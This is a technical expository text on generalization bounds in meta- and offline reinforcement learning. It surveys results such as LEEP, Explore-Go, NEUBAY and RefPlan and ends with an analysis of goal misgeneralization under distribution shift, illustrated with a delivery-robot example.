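The regret grows only logarithmically if, for any two contexts, the agent can reach a state where some action has clearly different results. The agent can then take two candidate contexts at a time, repeat the action that best distinguishes them and eliminate the one that fits the results less well. This method's regret grows with m². Mutti and Tamar prove that growth proportional to m is unavoidable without further assumptions, so the method is impractical when there are very many contexts.

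The agent can identify its context faster when the problem has more structure. If it can always find a test that eliminates at least 40% of the remaining candidates, it needs at most 14 tests to identify one context among 1,000, compared with 999 pairwise comparisons. A policy that produces useful information in any context is better still, such as lighting a torch before exploring in the dark. Similarly, the delivery robot's call to the clerk takes five steps regardless of how many dictionaries are possible.

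*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds that adding training contexts does not solve the whole problem. One term in its bound measures how much the agent's general knowledge depends on the particular training contexts, and it shrinks as their number grows. Another measures how much each adapted policy retains about its own context, and it stays above zero even with infinitely many training contexts.

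### When similar contexts are enough

An agent might seem to need little adaptation if the new context closely resembles the old ones. The simulation lemma, a classical result, makes this precise. Suppose that for every state and action, two contexts c and c' give rewards that differ by at most Δ_R. Suppose also that the probabilities they assign to any set of next states differ by at most Δ_T. If the total reward in an episode of H steps is between 0 and 1, then for every policy π

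|J(π, c) − J(π, c')| ≤ H(Δ_R + Δ_T)

Each step's difference in reward adds at most Δ_R to the gap between a policy's returns in the two contexts. Each step also adds a chance of at most Δ_T that the episode takes a different course, which can change the return by at most 1. With H = 100, Δ_R = 0.0001 and Δ_T = 0.0002, the policy's returns differ by at most 0.03. The best policy for one context then loses at most 0.06 relative to the best policy for the other, because switching contexts can lower its return by up to 0.03 and raise another policy's by up to 0.03.

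*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simulation lemma to justify a bound on regret in contexts outside the training set. The regret is at most the training error plus a constant times the distance from the new context to the nearest training context. More varied training contexts can reduce that distance, but a larger model can reduce only the training error. The bound assumes that return changes smoothly with the context, an assumption that can fail when tasks change abruptly.

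A change of goal is often abrupt in this sense. If a new dictionary moves the delivery from the kitchen to the laboratory, the reward at each of those doors changes by 1. The simulation lemma then bounds the difference in returns over a 100-step episode only by 100, which is no useful guarantee, even though the building and nearly all the rewards are the same.

### A shared policy that is hard to find

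Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) prove in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that even if one policy is optimal in every context, finding it can take an exponential amount of interaction.

The example is a tree with H levels, in which the agent turns left or right at each level. All contexts share the tree and differ only in which turns earn a reward. Halfway down, the tree divides into 2^(H/2 − 1) subtrees. In every context, each subtree has one path that earns a total of 1, in amounts of order 1/H. In one special subtree, this path is the same in all contexts. Within any one context, the path has the same relative position in all the other subtrees, but that position changes from context to context.

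This makes each context easy to solve on its own. The agent can enter any subtree, search a few levels down for the first small reward and follow the rewards from there. The path it finds has the same return as the shared path in that context, but will almost certainly be useless in others. Averaged over all contexts, any path other than the shared one has a return of at most 2/H, compared with 1 for the shared path.

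Malik and colleagues prove a lower bound under assumptions that favor the agent. It can sample contexts without using queries, and each query gives the result of any action in any state without the agent first having to travel there. A simple linear rule describes an optimal policy in each context, and rewards differ between contexts by only about 1/H. They nevertheless prove (Theorem 1) that finding a policy within 1/4 of the best linear one can take on the order of min(|A|^H, 2^d) queries, where d is the number of features that describe each state and action. By a corollary, even an agent that can practice in the new context may need exponentially many queries during training to solve it faster than an agent with no training.

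The construction seems to support a smaller exponent than the theorem states. Once the agent has solved one subtree, it can check the same position in all the others and look for the one that differs. This takes about 2^(H/2) queries instead of 2^H, which is still exponential. The agent would need roughly 500,000 checks for H = 40 and 600 trillion for H = 100.

The result does not conflict with the generalization bounds, which count contexts instead of queries. A modest sample of contexts would be enough to recognize the shared path, because it is the only one that earns 1 in all of them. The queries are needed to search through the paths.

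### Agreement from every state

The search becomes manageable if one policy is optimal in every context from every state, not only from the start. Malik and colleagues call this condition Strong Proximity. The tree example fails this condition because, once an agent enters an ordinary subtree, the correct turn depends on the context.

Their algorithm, GenRL, requires all contexts to share the same deterministic dynamics, so a given sequence of actions always leads to the same state. It builds a policy one time step at a time:

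1. Sample n contexts and follow the actions chosen so far to the current state.
2. Try each available action in each sampled context, and add its immediate reward to the highest return achievable from the next state in that context.
3. Average these totals over the sampled contexts, choose the action with the highest average and move to the next time step.

Step 2 allows a different continuation in each context, so the average can overstate the return of any single policy. In the tree, a total reward of 1 is available in every subtree in every context, so left and right tie at the top and GenRL has no basis for choosing the one that leads to the shared path. Under Strong Proximity, a single policy achieves the best continuation in every context, so the average no longer overstates the return.

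Theorem 2 guarantees a policy within ε of optimal in expectation, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of contexts sampled at each time step is

n = (H²/ε²) × ln(2H|A|/δ)

For H = 10, |A| = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 10,000 and the second is ln 1,600, or about 7.4. GenRL therefore needs about 74,000 contexts per time step, or 740,000 in total. If the shared policy is within α of optimal, the guarantee weakens by 3αH, or 0.3 for α = 0.01. Errors in estimating the highest achievable returns have a similar effect.

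GenRL uses many contexts to reduce the amount of search. With 4 actions and 10 steps, about a million action sequences are possible. By the union bound, 3,500 contexts would be enough to choose among them with the same accuracy, but trying every sequence in every context would take 3.7 billion episodes. GenRL needs about 3 million trials, plus whatever it takes to calculate the highest achievable returns.

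Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is far from practical, because real contexts seldom share identical states and deterministic dynamics. They suggest it could apply to driving in several countries if a known function translated each country's traffic signs into their meanings. The delivery robot has no such function for its cards and has to learn one.

### Policies that remember

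The guarantees from Ye and colleagues and Malik and colleagues cover policies that depend only on the current state and time step. An agent that is unsure of its context usually does better if it also remembers what has happened in the episode. *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) studies how well policies with this memory generalize when the agent trains on n sampled contexts and cannot observe which one it is in.

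A policy with unrestricted memory can respond differently to every possible history. With |S| states, |A| actions and R possible rewards, there are about (|S||A|R)^T histories of T steps, and the logarithm of the number of policies grows at the same rate. For 10 states, 4 actions and 2 possible rewards, the union bound gives these numbers of training contexts for a gap of at most 0.1, with returns between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05:

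| Steps | Without memory | With unrestricted memory |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,700 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 7,100 | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| 20 | 14,000 | 8 × 10³⁹ |

These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary. Tamar and colleagues therefore construct a problem in which the number of contexts needed grows exponentially. Each hidden context is one of the 2^T equally likely strings of T binary digits. The agent first watches a sequence of states that spells out the string, with a small chance of error in each digit. It then chooses between two actions, one with cost 0 and the other with cost 1. An arbitrary rule determines which action is right for each string.

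Suppose the agent trains on 2^T randomly drawn contexts. Some strings come up more than once, and about 37% never come up. At T = 20, a little over a million draws miss about 390,000 strings. When given a missed string, the policy with the best training average treats it as a misreading of some training string and takes the action that was correct for that training string. This action is correct for the missed string about half the time, so the policy's average loss over all strings is about 0.18, compared with almost 0 for an agent that knows the rule.

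No other method would do better than plain training on the missing strings, though Tamar and colleagues present the result as a failure of plain training. The rule is arbitrary, so the right action for one string is no evidence about the right action for another. The problem is equivalent to learning a separate answer for each of a million unrelated cards, except that the agent reads each card one digit at a time and needs memory to do it.

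If the agent can repeat the episode in the same context, it learns which action is right from the first cost it observes. If it uses this information, it makes at most one mistake over ten episodes.

Memory can also help an agent overfit, as in the speedrunning example. Tamar and colleagues describe a choice between two options whose rewards are fixed within a context and drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A sensible agent tries both and then keeps choosing the better one. Another policy could try both, then choose the better option if the pair of rewards matches a memorized training context and the worse option otherwise. This policy earns the same return in training as the sensible agent, averaging about 2/3 per choice after the trials, but it averages only about 1/3 in new contexts, however many contexts it trained on.

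### Regularization and stability

Tamar and colleagues discourage such policies by adding a training penalty equal to λ times a measure of how concentrated the policy's action probabilities are. The penalty is meant to make training stable, meaning that removing any one training context hardly changes the policy. A context with little influence on the policy is almost like a new one, so the policy's return there is a fair indication of its return in new contexts.

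The main idea of the proof fits in one inequality. Let x be the distance between the policies trained with and without a particular context. Because of the penalty, moving a distance x away from the best policy worsens the regularized training score by at least about λx². But one context makes up only 1/n of the training average, so removing it can account for a change of at most about bx/n, where b measures how strongly the policy affects return. Hence

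λx² ≤ bx/n, and so x ≤ b/(λn)

The first step is harder to prove in reinforcement learning than in many supervised problems because return is not a convex function of the policy. Tamar and colleagues prove it using recent results on how quickly a standard optimization method converges when the objective includes such a penalty.

A larger λ makes the policy more stable but also moves it further from the policy with the highest return. With the best λ, the bound on the loss falls in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many contexts. The bound also grows roughly in proportion to D, the largest factor by which a history can be more likely in one context than in another under the same policy. If each step can double this factor, D is about a million after 20 steps.

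A delivery robot might train in many companies, each with its own dictionary. If knocking on a door always succeeds in one company and never does in another, D is infinite and the bound doesn't apply. If staff mix up the rooms one time in ten, a knock is at most nine times as likely to succeed in one company as in another. With at most two knocks per episode and no other differences between companies, D is at most 9² = 81. The bound is therefore much better when contexts differ in only a few steps.

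For a finite set of contexts, a second version of the bound replaces D with the probability of the rarest context. In the digit-string problem that probability is 1 in 2^T, so the bound becomes useful only with many more than 2^T training contexts. This is consistent with the lower bound, which holds for every regularization method.

### Learning a smoothed distribution

In *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022) regularize the distribution of contexts instead of the policy. They describe each context by a vector of d numbers, such as the coordinates of a goal. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve around each training vector and averages the curves into a smooth distribution. The agent then trains on contexts drawn from this distribution, including many not in the training set.

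If f is the true distribution and f̂ the estimate, the policy that is Bayes-optimal for f̂ loses at most

2 × (largest possible total cost) × ‖f − f̂‖₁

where ‖f − f̂‖₁ is the total absolute difference between the distributions. The largest possible total cost is proportional to the number of steps, so the bound grows only linearly with T, even for policies with memory. The policy can be as complicated as necessary, because training can generate as many contexts from f̂ as it needs.

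The number of training contexts needed now depends on the dimension d. If the true density changes at a limited rate, the error falls in proportion to (ln n / n)^(1/(2 + d)). Making this factor 0.1 takes about 9,000 training contexts for d = 1 and about 30 trillion for d = 10. A table of all the transition and reward probabilities for 10 states, 4 actions and 2 possible rewards has 480 entries, far too many for this method. Rimon and colleagues therefore extend it to contexts that vary mainly along a few dimensions. They compress the vectors and then estimate the distribution in the smaller space. Their bound for this version adds a compression error that can grow with T².

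They also tried the idea with VariBAD, a meta-reinforcement learning algorithm that summarizes the history of an episode in a short vector. Their version estimates a smooth distribution of these vectors and uses it to generate extra training contexts. The agent had to find a goal somewhere on a semicircle, and they tested it on 50 new goals. With 20 or 30 training goals, the extra contexts modestly improved its return. With 10, both versions generalized badly, and with 40, the original VariBAD was already close to optimal. Generating contexts by averaging the vectors of training contexts worked less well, possibly because a point halfway between two goals on a semicircle lies inside it, where there are no goals.

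Picture cards pose a similar problem, because the rooms for two cards do not determine the room for a drawing halfway between them. For a finite set of unrelated contexts, Rimon and colleagues count how often each one occurs in training rather than smoothing. Their bound requires about 800 times as many training contexts as there are possible contexts to limit the loss to a tenth of the largest possible cost.

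### The price of memory

Agents that use memory can do much better in unfamiliar contexts, but the guarantees for them are weaker. For a memoryless policy, the number of training contexts the union bound requires grows in proportion to episode length. But this guarantee compares the agent only with other memoryless policies, and even the best of these may do badly when the agent is unsure what the context requires. With unrestricted memory, the guarantee compares the agent with the Bayes-optimal policy, but the bounds depend exponentially on episode length or the dimension of the contexts unless the contexts have helpful structure.

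Memory alone does not raise the limit on the generalization gap. A robot that tries the rooms in a fixed order has to remember which doors it has tried, but its makers can choose this strategy before training. With 200 training contexts, the limit on its gap is then about 0.20, as for any delivery policy fixed in advance. The large numbers arise when training can choose freely among all the ways of responding to a history. A recurrent network allows fewer choices, and the earlier covering argument for smooth networks applies to it too. But the guarantee then compares the agent only with the best strategy the network can represent.

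## What happens when agents are trained with these ideas?

The best policy in the epistemic POMDP needs a posterior over environments and usually a memory of the episode. Both take a lot of computation, so every practical method omits or approximates at least one of them. LEEP, the algorithm that Ghosh and colleagues derived from their theory, uses no memory and replaces the posterior with a few resampled sets of training levels.

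### Several policies in one

Suppose the learner has n sampled environments M₁, …, Mₙ in place of the full posterior. It could train one policy in each by ordinary methods for MDPs and then combine them into a single policy π. But policies that do well separately may call for incompatible actions. Proposition 6.1 limits the damage. If all the policies are memoryless,

return of π ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢ(πᵢ) − C × (1/n) Σᵢ E[ √KL(πᵢ ‖ π) ], where C = √2 × r_max / (1 − γ)²

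The left-hand side is the average return of π over the n environments. On the right, Jᵢ(πᵢ) is the return of policy i in its own environment, r_max is the size of the largest reward, and the expectation is over the states that policy i visits there. The combined policy π is therefore guaranteed to do well if each separate policy does well in its own environment and π acts much like each of them.

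The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice in C because π can deviate at many steps and each deviation can affect all later rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C is about 14,000, although no policy's discounted return can exceed 100. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the average of √KL is below 0.007. If two policies take the red-bordered microscope to different rooms and π chooses between them with a coin flip, √KL is 0.83 at the point where their routes diverge. Ghosh and colleagues wanted a training objective and did not aim for a tight bound.

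In Proposition 6.2, the learner chooses all n policies together to maximize the right-hand side of the bound in Proposition 6.1, instead of training each policy alone. The combined policy is then as good as the best memoryless policy for the n environments. If all n policies were copies of that best policy, the penalty would be zero and the right-hand side would equal its return. The maximum is therefore at least this high, and by Proposition 6.1 the combined policy earns at least the maximum.

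LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP) turns this into an algorithm:

1. Draw n bootstrap samples of the training contexts.
2. Train one policy on each set with PPO.
3. At each update, penalize policy i by α × KL(πᵢ ‖ π) for differing from the combined policy π.
4. In π, give each action the largest probability that any of the n policies gives it, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

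Suppose three of four policies turn left and the fourth turns right. Averaging them would give a right turn a probability of 0.25, but step 4 gives it 0.5. This lowers the penalty on the fourth policy from 1.39α to 0.69α, so training pushes it less strongly to match the others. Ghosh and colleagues chose this "optimistic" rule because the best policy may need actions that look bad in most or even all of the candidate environments.

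The theory does not settle the choice between the two rules. If the four votes stood for posterior probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 in the picture-labeling game, both rules would make one wrong guess on average. The square-root rule would average 0.87 wrong guesses by giving the less likely label a probability of 0.37, which is between the probabilities the two rules give it. LEEP also drops the square root from the penalty and uses a value of α found by trial and error on one game, so the guarantee in Proposition 6.2 does not apply to it.

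### LEEP on Procgen

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP in 2021 on four Procgen games in which earlier agents had shown large generalization gaps. They used 200 training levels at the easier difficulty setting, four policies and five random seeds. They compared LEEP with a PPO agent that had a bonus for randomness. Both methods had the same total number of steps, so each of LEEP's policies gathered a quarter as much experience as the PPO agent.

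On new levels, LEEP earned clearly higher returns than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish, its returns were about the same but varied less between seeds. Its generalization gap was smaller in all four games, and its training return was at least as high as PPO's.

With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's return on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the untrained policy, which acts at random. LEEP avoided this decline. This result fits the partial-observability account best, because an agent that had learned nothing about new mazes should do no worse than random. To do worse, it probably has to become confident in wrong actions, such as repeatedly walking into the same wall.

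Ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, show that LEEP's advantage comes only partly from having four policies. Four policies without the disagreement penalty did better than PPO on new levels of Maze but worse than LEEP. Averaging the policies' probabilities instead of taking the largest also lowered the return. Distral, an older method that links policies for separate tasks, learned the training levels faster but did not generalize as well.

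LEEP may work partly by discouraging policies from memorizing levels, which is the purpose of Bertran and colleagues' consensus policy. Both methods link policies trained on different subsets of levels. With four resampled sets, about 84% of the training levels are missing from at least one set, so a policy that memorizes a route through such a level will often be penalized for differing from a policy that never trained there. The experiments do not separate this effect from better handling of uncertainty.

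LEEP also uses little of what the theory recommends. Its final policy has no memory, so it cannot rule out an action that has just failed. At most, it can act more randomly where the ensemble members disagree. Ghosh and colleagues could not easily improve their crude approximation of the posterior by adding samples, because limited GPU memory made a larger ensemble impractical.

### Exploring more during training

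An agent can also fail in new contexts because it saw too little of its training contexts. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by beginning each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. The main agent then takes over from the state they reach and learns only from what follows.

One demonstration uses a cross-shaped grid. The agent starts at the end of one arm and must reach the center. Each of the four training tasks has its own starting arm and background color, so along the direct routes the color alone determines the right move. Once a PPO agent has learned these routes, it rarely leaves them during training. It performed nearly perfectly in training but did not reliably reach the center when the background was a new color.

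Explore-Go began each episode with up to eight random steps, which could move the agent into other arms, so the agent saw each color in many positions. Over 100 seeds, Explore-Go learned more slowly than PPO but did significantly better with new colors.

Weltevrede and colleagues describe the extra states as implicit data augmentation that teaches the agent to ignore the background. Data from the direct routes fit both a color rule and a position rule, and exploration supplies the data that distinguish them. Exploration therefore narrows the Bayesian posterior, whereas LEEP is designed to help the agent act well under the posterior it already has.

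Exploration cannot remove every ambiguity, because the context stays fixed for the whole episode. The delivery robot can explore every corridor with a saucepan card, but it cannot change the card's border from red to blue. If every training card fits both the picture rule and the border rule, the robot cannot find out which rule is right by exploring more.

On Procgen, with 200 training levels, 100 test levels and five seeds, Explore-Go made no significant difference in 11 of 16 games. It seemed to help in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot and to hurt slightly in Chaser and Ninja. In the three games where it seemed to help, other objects move on their own, so even an agent that explores badly ends up in varied situations. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploration agent, which was rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states, was not very good at finding them in the other games. The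 exploratory steps also left the main agent with less data than PPO had.

LEEP and Explore-Go helped in different games. LEEP improved on PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, where Explore-Go made no significant difference. Only Explore-Go appeared to raise the average return in BigFish. This is weak evidence because the two methods were tested in separate experiments with five seeds per method, but it suggests that limited experience and poor handling of uncertainty are separate problems.

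Exploration at test time is closer to the epistemic POMDP. Weltevrede and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Zisselman and colleagues. Its agent, like the zookeeper's robot at the windows, explores a new level until it reaches states where it is confident of solving the task, and then relies on what it has learned.

### Copying a policy several times

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate an agent's existing policy, the teacher. The student sometimes generalizes better than the teacher. One proposed reason is that the student learns from fixed targets, whereas the targets in reinforcement learning keep changing as the agent improves. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on symmetry.

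In one example, a robot arm has to reach a goal at the center of a circle. Its shoulder is on the circle, and the best joint movements are the same wherever the shoulder is. The agent trains with the shoulder at four positions 90° apart and is tested with it anywhere on the circle. A student can match the teacher at all four positions and still respond unpredictably between them, partly because of its random initial weights. Averaging many students reduces this effect.

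For an idealized ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely wide networks, the output changes under any rotation by at most

κ × C(x)

where C(x) depends on the input x but not on the rotation, and κ measures how far a rotation can be from the nearest one in the training data. For points in a plane, κ is 0.77 with four evenly spaced positions and 0.39 with eight. Weltevrede and colleagues combine this with a second result, which limits how much return a student loses by differing from the optimal policy in the states that policy visits. The resulting bound improves with more students and with more varied training states.

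The students in the ensemble can all learn from one stored dataset, so together they need only a fraction of the experience used in the original training. In experiments that did not meet the theory's strict assumptions, an ensemble distilled on diverse data generalized significantly better than the original agent.

This explanation does not involve partial observability. It could account for the advantage LEEP kept without the disagreement penalty, since those four policies were also an ensemble, but it cannot easily account for the further gain from the penalty. The symmetry argument also applies only to changes that should not affect the agent's actions, such as a different drawing style on the card, and not to changes that should, such as a different picture.

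### Practicing in many possible worlds

Recent work on offline reinforcement learning follows the theory more closely. Ni and colleagues train NEUBAY, an agent with a recurrent policy, in an ensemble of 100 learned models. Each imagined episode uses a single model throughout, just as the epistemic POMDP keeps the same environment until the episode ends.

Most offline methods, like PERM, are conservative, which means that they penalize actions that the data barely cover. Ni and colleagues compare this with NEUBAY's Bayesian approach on their two-option example, with 100 choices per episode. The option in the data gives a reward half the time, and a sufficiently conservative agent always takes it. A Bayesian agent tries the other option for a while and then settles on whichever seems better. This loses a little reward if the unfamiliar option is worse and gains much more if it is considerably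 better.

In larger tasks, overestimated rewards become a problem. The agent estimates the value of an action by simulating some steps in a learned model and adding its own estimate of the rewards after that. Without a penalty for unfamiliar actions, this added estimate tends to be too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, it keeps 95% of its weight after five simulated steps but less than 1% after 500. NEUBAY therefore simulates long episodes and stops when its learned models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data.

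This rule strongly affected performance. On 12 simulated walking and running datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and a well-trained reference agent gets 100. When the episodes stopped at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, the average fell to 22.5. With five models instead of 100, it was 65.9.

Ni and colleagues also trained a version without memory, which gives a more direct test of the theory than LEEP does:

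| Benchmark | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| Robotic hand (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 36.4 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 1.3 |

The last two rows leave out datasets on which the agent scored zero. Memory helped on three of the four benchmarks and was essential in the maze. It made little difference in NeoRL, whose data come from more predictable policies and cover fewer situations.

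NEUBAY does not outperform conservative methods overall. It had the best average score on seven of 33 datasets, and three of those leads were statistically significant. On the D4RL walking and running tasks, the best conservative method scored 83.6. Across the six maze datasets, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, while the best conservative method that also learns a model averaged 64.9.

The results largely match the two-option example. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies and on 5 of 7 datasets from better policies with moderately varied data. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets that came from good policies and covered few situations. There is less to gain from trying something new when the data already show a good way to act.

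To get these scores, Ni and colleagues chose two training settings for each dataset according to how well the resulting agent did in the true environment. The methods they compare with were tuned the same way. Proposition 5.1 does not account for the extra information this tuning provides. A developer who cannot run trials in the true environment should expect lower scores.

### Planning with a belief

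An agent can also use its uncertainty when it plans. RefPlan, introduced in *Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), adds this ability to a policy already trained by another method. A network turns the episode so far into a belief about a hidden variable m, which stands for the environment's dynamics and rewards. The planner draws up to 16 values of m from this belief. For each value, it simulates many action sequences suggested by the existing policy and averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with higher predicted return. It then averages these plans over the values of m, takes the first action and replans at the next step.

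Jeong and colleagues tested RefPlan with simulated robots that started in unfamiliar states. Across three robots and three training methods, the policies alone scored 65.8 on average. Adding LOOP, an existing planner that penalizes uncertain predictions, raised the average to 77.8, and RefPlan raised it to 81.4. LOOP therefore achieved about three quarters of RefPlan's improvement without using a belief.

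In a wider set of tests from ordinary starting states, RefPlan improved the policies by 11.6% on average and LOOP by 5.3%. Extra computation could explain part of this difference, but RefPlan still had the higher average in all six comparisons when LOOP ran 16 times its usual number of simulations. It led by 10.4 points in one comparison (93.6 to 83.2) and by 0.1 to 3.6 points in the others. Each average comes from only three seeds.

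The belief seemed to matter more under some changes in dynamics than others. On steep slopes, a simulated running robot scored 2,123 with its original policy, 3,245 with LOOP and 6,238 with RefPlan. With a disabled joint, the two planners scored almost the same, at 6,088 and 6,190.

RefPlan's final averaging step can work badly when the uncertainty is about a goal. If one value of m calls for a left turn and another for a right turn, the average may send the robot straight ahead into a wall. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one plan at random may be better when there are several distinct good plans. Each plan also takes one value of m as given, so planning assigns no benefit to finding out which value is right, and a delivery robot that planned this way would have no reason to call the clerk.

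In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) use a belief about the environment's dynamics to improve behavioral foundation models. These models learn from recorded data without rewards and can then pursue any of a wide range of reward functions. If the data come from buildings with different open doors, the standard version averages over the layouts and may learn a route that suits none of them. Bobrin and colleagues add a network that infers the current dynamics from a short sample of movements. In tests that included unseen mazes and wind directions, returns were up to twice those of earlier methods.

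They call this zero-shot, but the sample comes from exploration in the new context before the task begins, which counts as practice under the stricter definition used earlier. The user also supplies the reward function directly, so the agent never has to work out which goal a cue refers to.

In their analysis, one part of the bound on a fixed-capacity model's loss stays the same or grows as training environments are added, because the same network has to represent all of them. More environments also bring more data, which reduces another part of the error. The bound does not determine which effect is larger, so it does not guarantee that training on more environments will reduce the loss.

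### Learning from one context and its derivatives

At the other extreme, an agent might train in a single context. The linear approximations in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* use derivatives, which measure how quickly the rewards and dynamics change as the context changes. Suppose an action in context c₀ led to a next state s' and a reward r. For a nearby context c₀ + Δ, the method creates an artificial example:

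new next state = s' + (∂T/∂c) × Δ

new reward = r + (∂R/∂c) × Δ + (∂R/∂s') × (∂T/∂c) × Δ

Here T gives the next state. The last term appears because the context can change the reward indirectly, by changing where the agent ends up.

In one of the test environments, the next state is s + a + c, and the reward is the next state times c. At the training context c₀ = 0.5, a next state of s' = 1 gives a reward of r = 0.5. For Δ = 0.1, the formula gives a reward of 0.65, and the true value is 0.66. For Δ = 0.2, it gives 0.80, and the true value is 0.84. Doubling Δ, the distance from the training context, quadruples the error from 0.01 to 0.04. Under smoothness assumptions, the error in the estimated value of each action has an upper bound that also grows with the square of the distance.

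Some experiments used contexts that set the goal, such as the speed at which a simulated cheetah should run or the direction in which a four-legged robot should walk. These experiments compared training on artificial examples with ordinary training in a single context and with training on real samples from nearby contexts. In most contexts, the artificial examples worked about as well as the real ones and better than ordinary training. For target speeds between 0 and 2, the cheetah did nearly as well as at the speed it had trained on. Above 2.6, ordinary training did best.

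In ordinary training, the agent receives the target speed as an input, but if that input never changes, the data contain no evidence of what it means. The derivative of the reward provides this evidence by showing how the reward would have changed if the target had been slightly different. The designers can calculate it because their formula for the reward includes the target speed. The delivery robot's makers have no such formula for picture cards, and one would already contain the dictionary that the robot has to learn.

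## What does a guarantee on return say about the goal the agent learned?

An agent can achieve a high return while misreading some of its contexts, as long as its mistakes are rare or reduce the return only slightly. To turn a guarantee on return into one on goal binding, we need to know how much each mistake reduces the return.

### From regret to misbinding

The regret of a policy π in context c is the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible return in that context:

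regret(π, c) = max over π' of J(π', c) − J(π, c)

Regret is never negative. Suppose its average over contexts is at most ε, and the agent has a regret of at least Δ in every context that it misbinds. Those contexts alone contribute at least Δ × P(misbinding) to the average, so

P(misbinding) ≤ ε/Δ

For the delivery robot, first heading for the wrong room counts as a misbinding, even if the robot later delivers the parcel. Suppose ε is 0.02. If every such mistake leads to a detour of at least 50 steps, Δ is 0.5, and the robot misreads at most 4% of cards. If the wrong room is always next door to the right one, a mistake adds only one step and Δ is 0.01. The formula then gives an uninformative bound of 200%, because the robot could misread every card and still have an average regret of only 0.01.

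How many cards the robot could be misreading also depends on what it does after a mistake. A robot that knocks at the wrong door until time runs out loses 1.80, while one that drives on to the right room 20 steps away loses 0.20. At the same average regret of 0.02, the first robot misreads at most 1.1% of cards, but the second may misread 10%. Memory makes the robot more useful but also makes a high return weaker evidence that it reads its cards correctly.

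An agent can learn a wrong goal without losing any return. For example, a robot that always goes to the nearest door has no regret wherever the nearest door is the right one. A return bound therefore limits only the wrong goals that lower return in the kinds of contexts the developers sample. High regret doesn't prove that the agent learned a wrong goal, because a robot with the right goal also loses return if it gets stuck on a ramp.

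The argument depends on regret relative to the best policy for each context, but most of the earlier bounds are for regret relative to the best single policy. These are the same if one policy in the class is optimal in every context. If the robot's makers choose among a million policies, including one that is optimal in every context, then by the union bound they need about 350,000 training contexts to guarantee an average regret of 0.02 with 95% confidence.

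### When the mix of contexts changes

Suppose cards for the pharmacy have a probability of 0.001 in training. A sample of 200 training contexts then has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of containing none of them. The makers would need about 3,000 contexts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Now a hospital buys the robot, and pharmacy cards make up 20% of its deliveries. With returns on a scale from 0 to 1, a goal error on these cards can lower the expected return at the hospital by up to 0.20. The earlier bounds still hold because they concern the training distribution, where complete failure on pharmacy cards lowers the expected return by at most 0.001.

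The total-variation distance measures how far the distribution in use, q, differs from the training distribution, p:

TV(p, q) = ½ × Σ |p(c) − q(c)|, summed over all contexts c

This is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Each unit of probability that moves can change the expected return by at most 1, so for every policy π

|E_p[J(π, c)] − E_q[J(π, c)]| ≤ TV(p, q)

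If the other cards keep their relative frequencies, the distance for the hospital is 0.20 − 0.001 = 0.199. The probability of misbinding can also rise by at most this amount, so a robot that misbinds at most 4% of contexts in training could misbind up to about 24% in the hospital.

The bound is exact in the worst case, when all the errors fall on contexts that have become more common. But it doesn't account for how similar contexts are. If a customer uses an entirely new set of cards, the distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous, even if the new drawings look almost the same as the old ones.

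### How common must the telling contexts be?

The pharmacy example assumes that the robot has learned the wrong goal for a rare kind of card. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines when training allows this. It classifies contexts by how well policies that are optimal for a proxy goal perform under the true goal. In a non-distinguishing context, every such policy is also optimal for the true goal. In a C-distinguishing context, at least one falls more than C short of the best return under the true goal.

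Suppose distinguishing contexts make up a share α of contexts in training and a larger share β in use, and returns lie between 0 and 1. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, some policy is within ε of optimal in training but pursues the proxy optimally in use and loses more than βC in use. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing contexts and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its training loss is at most α. For example, if α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, a policy can be within 0.02 of optimal in training and still lose more than 0.45 in use.

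The theorem shows only that this is possible, not which near-optimal policy training will find. The ε/Δ argument gives a partial converse. If distinguishing contexts make up more than 4% of training, a policy that loses at least 0.5 in every one of them can't be within 0.02 of optimal in training. A policy that is within 0.02 of optimal could still pursue the proxy in some of those contexts.

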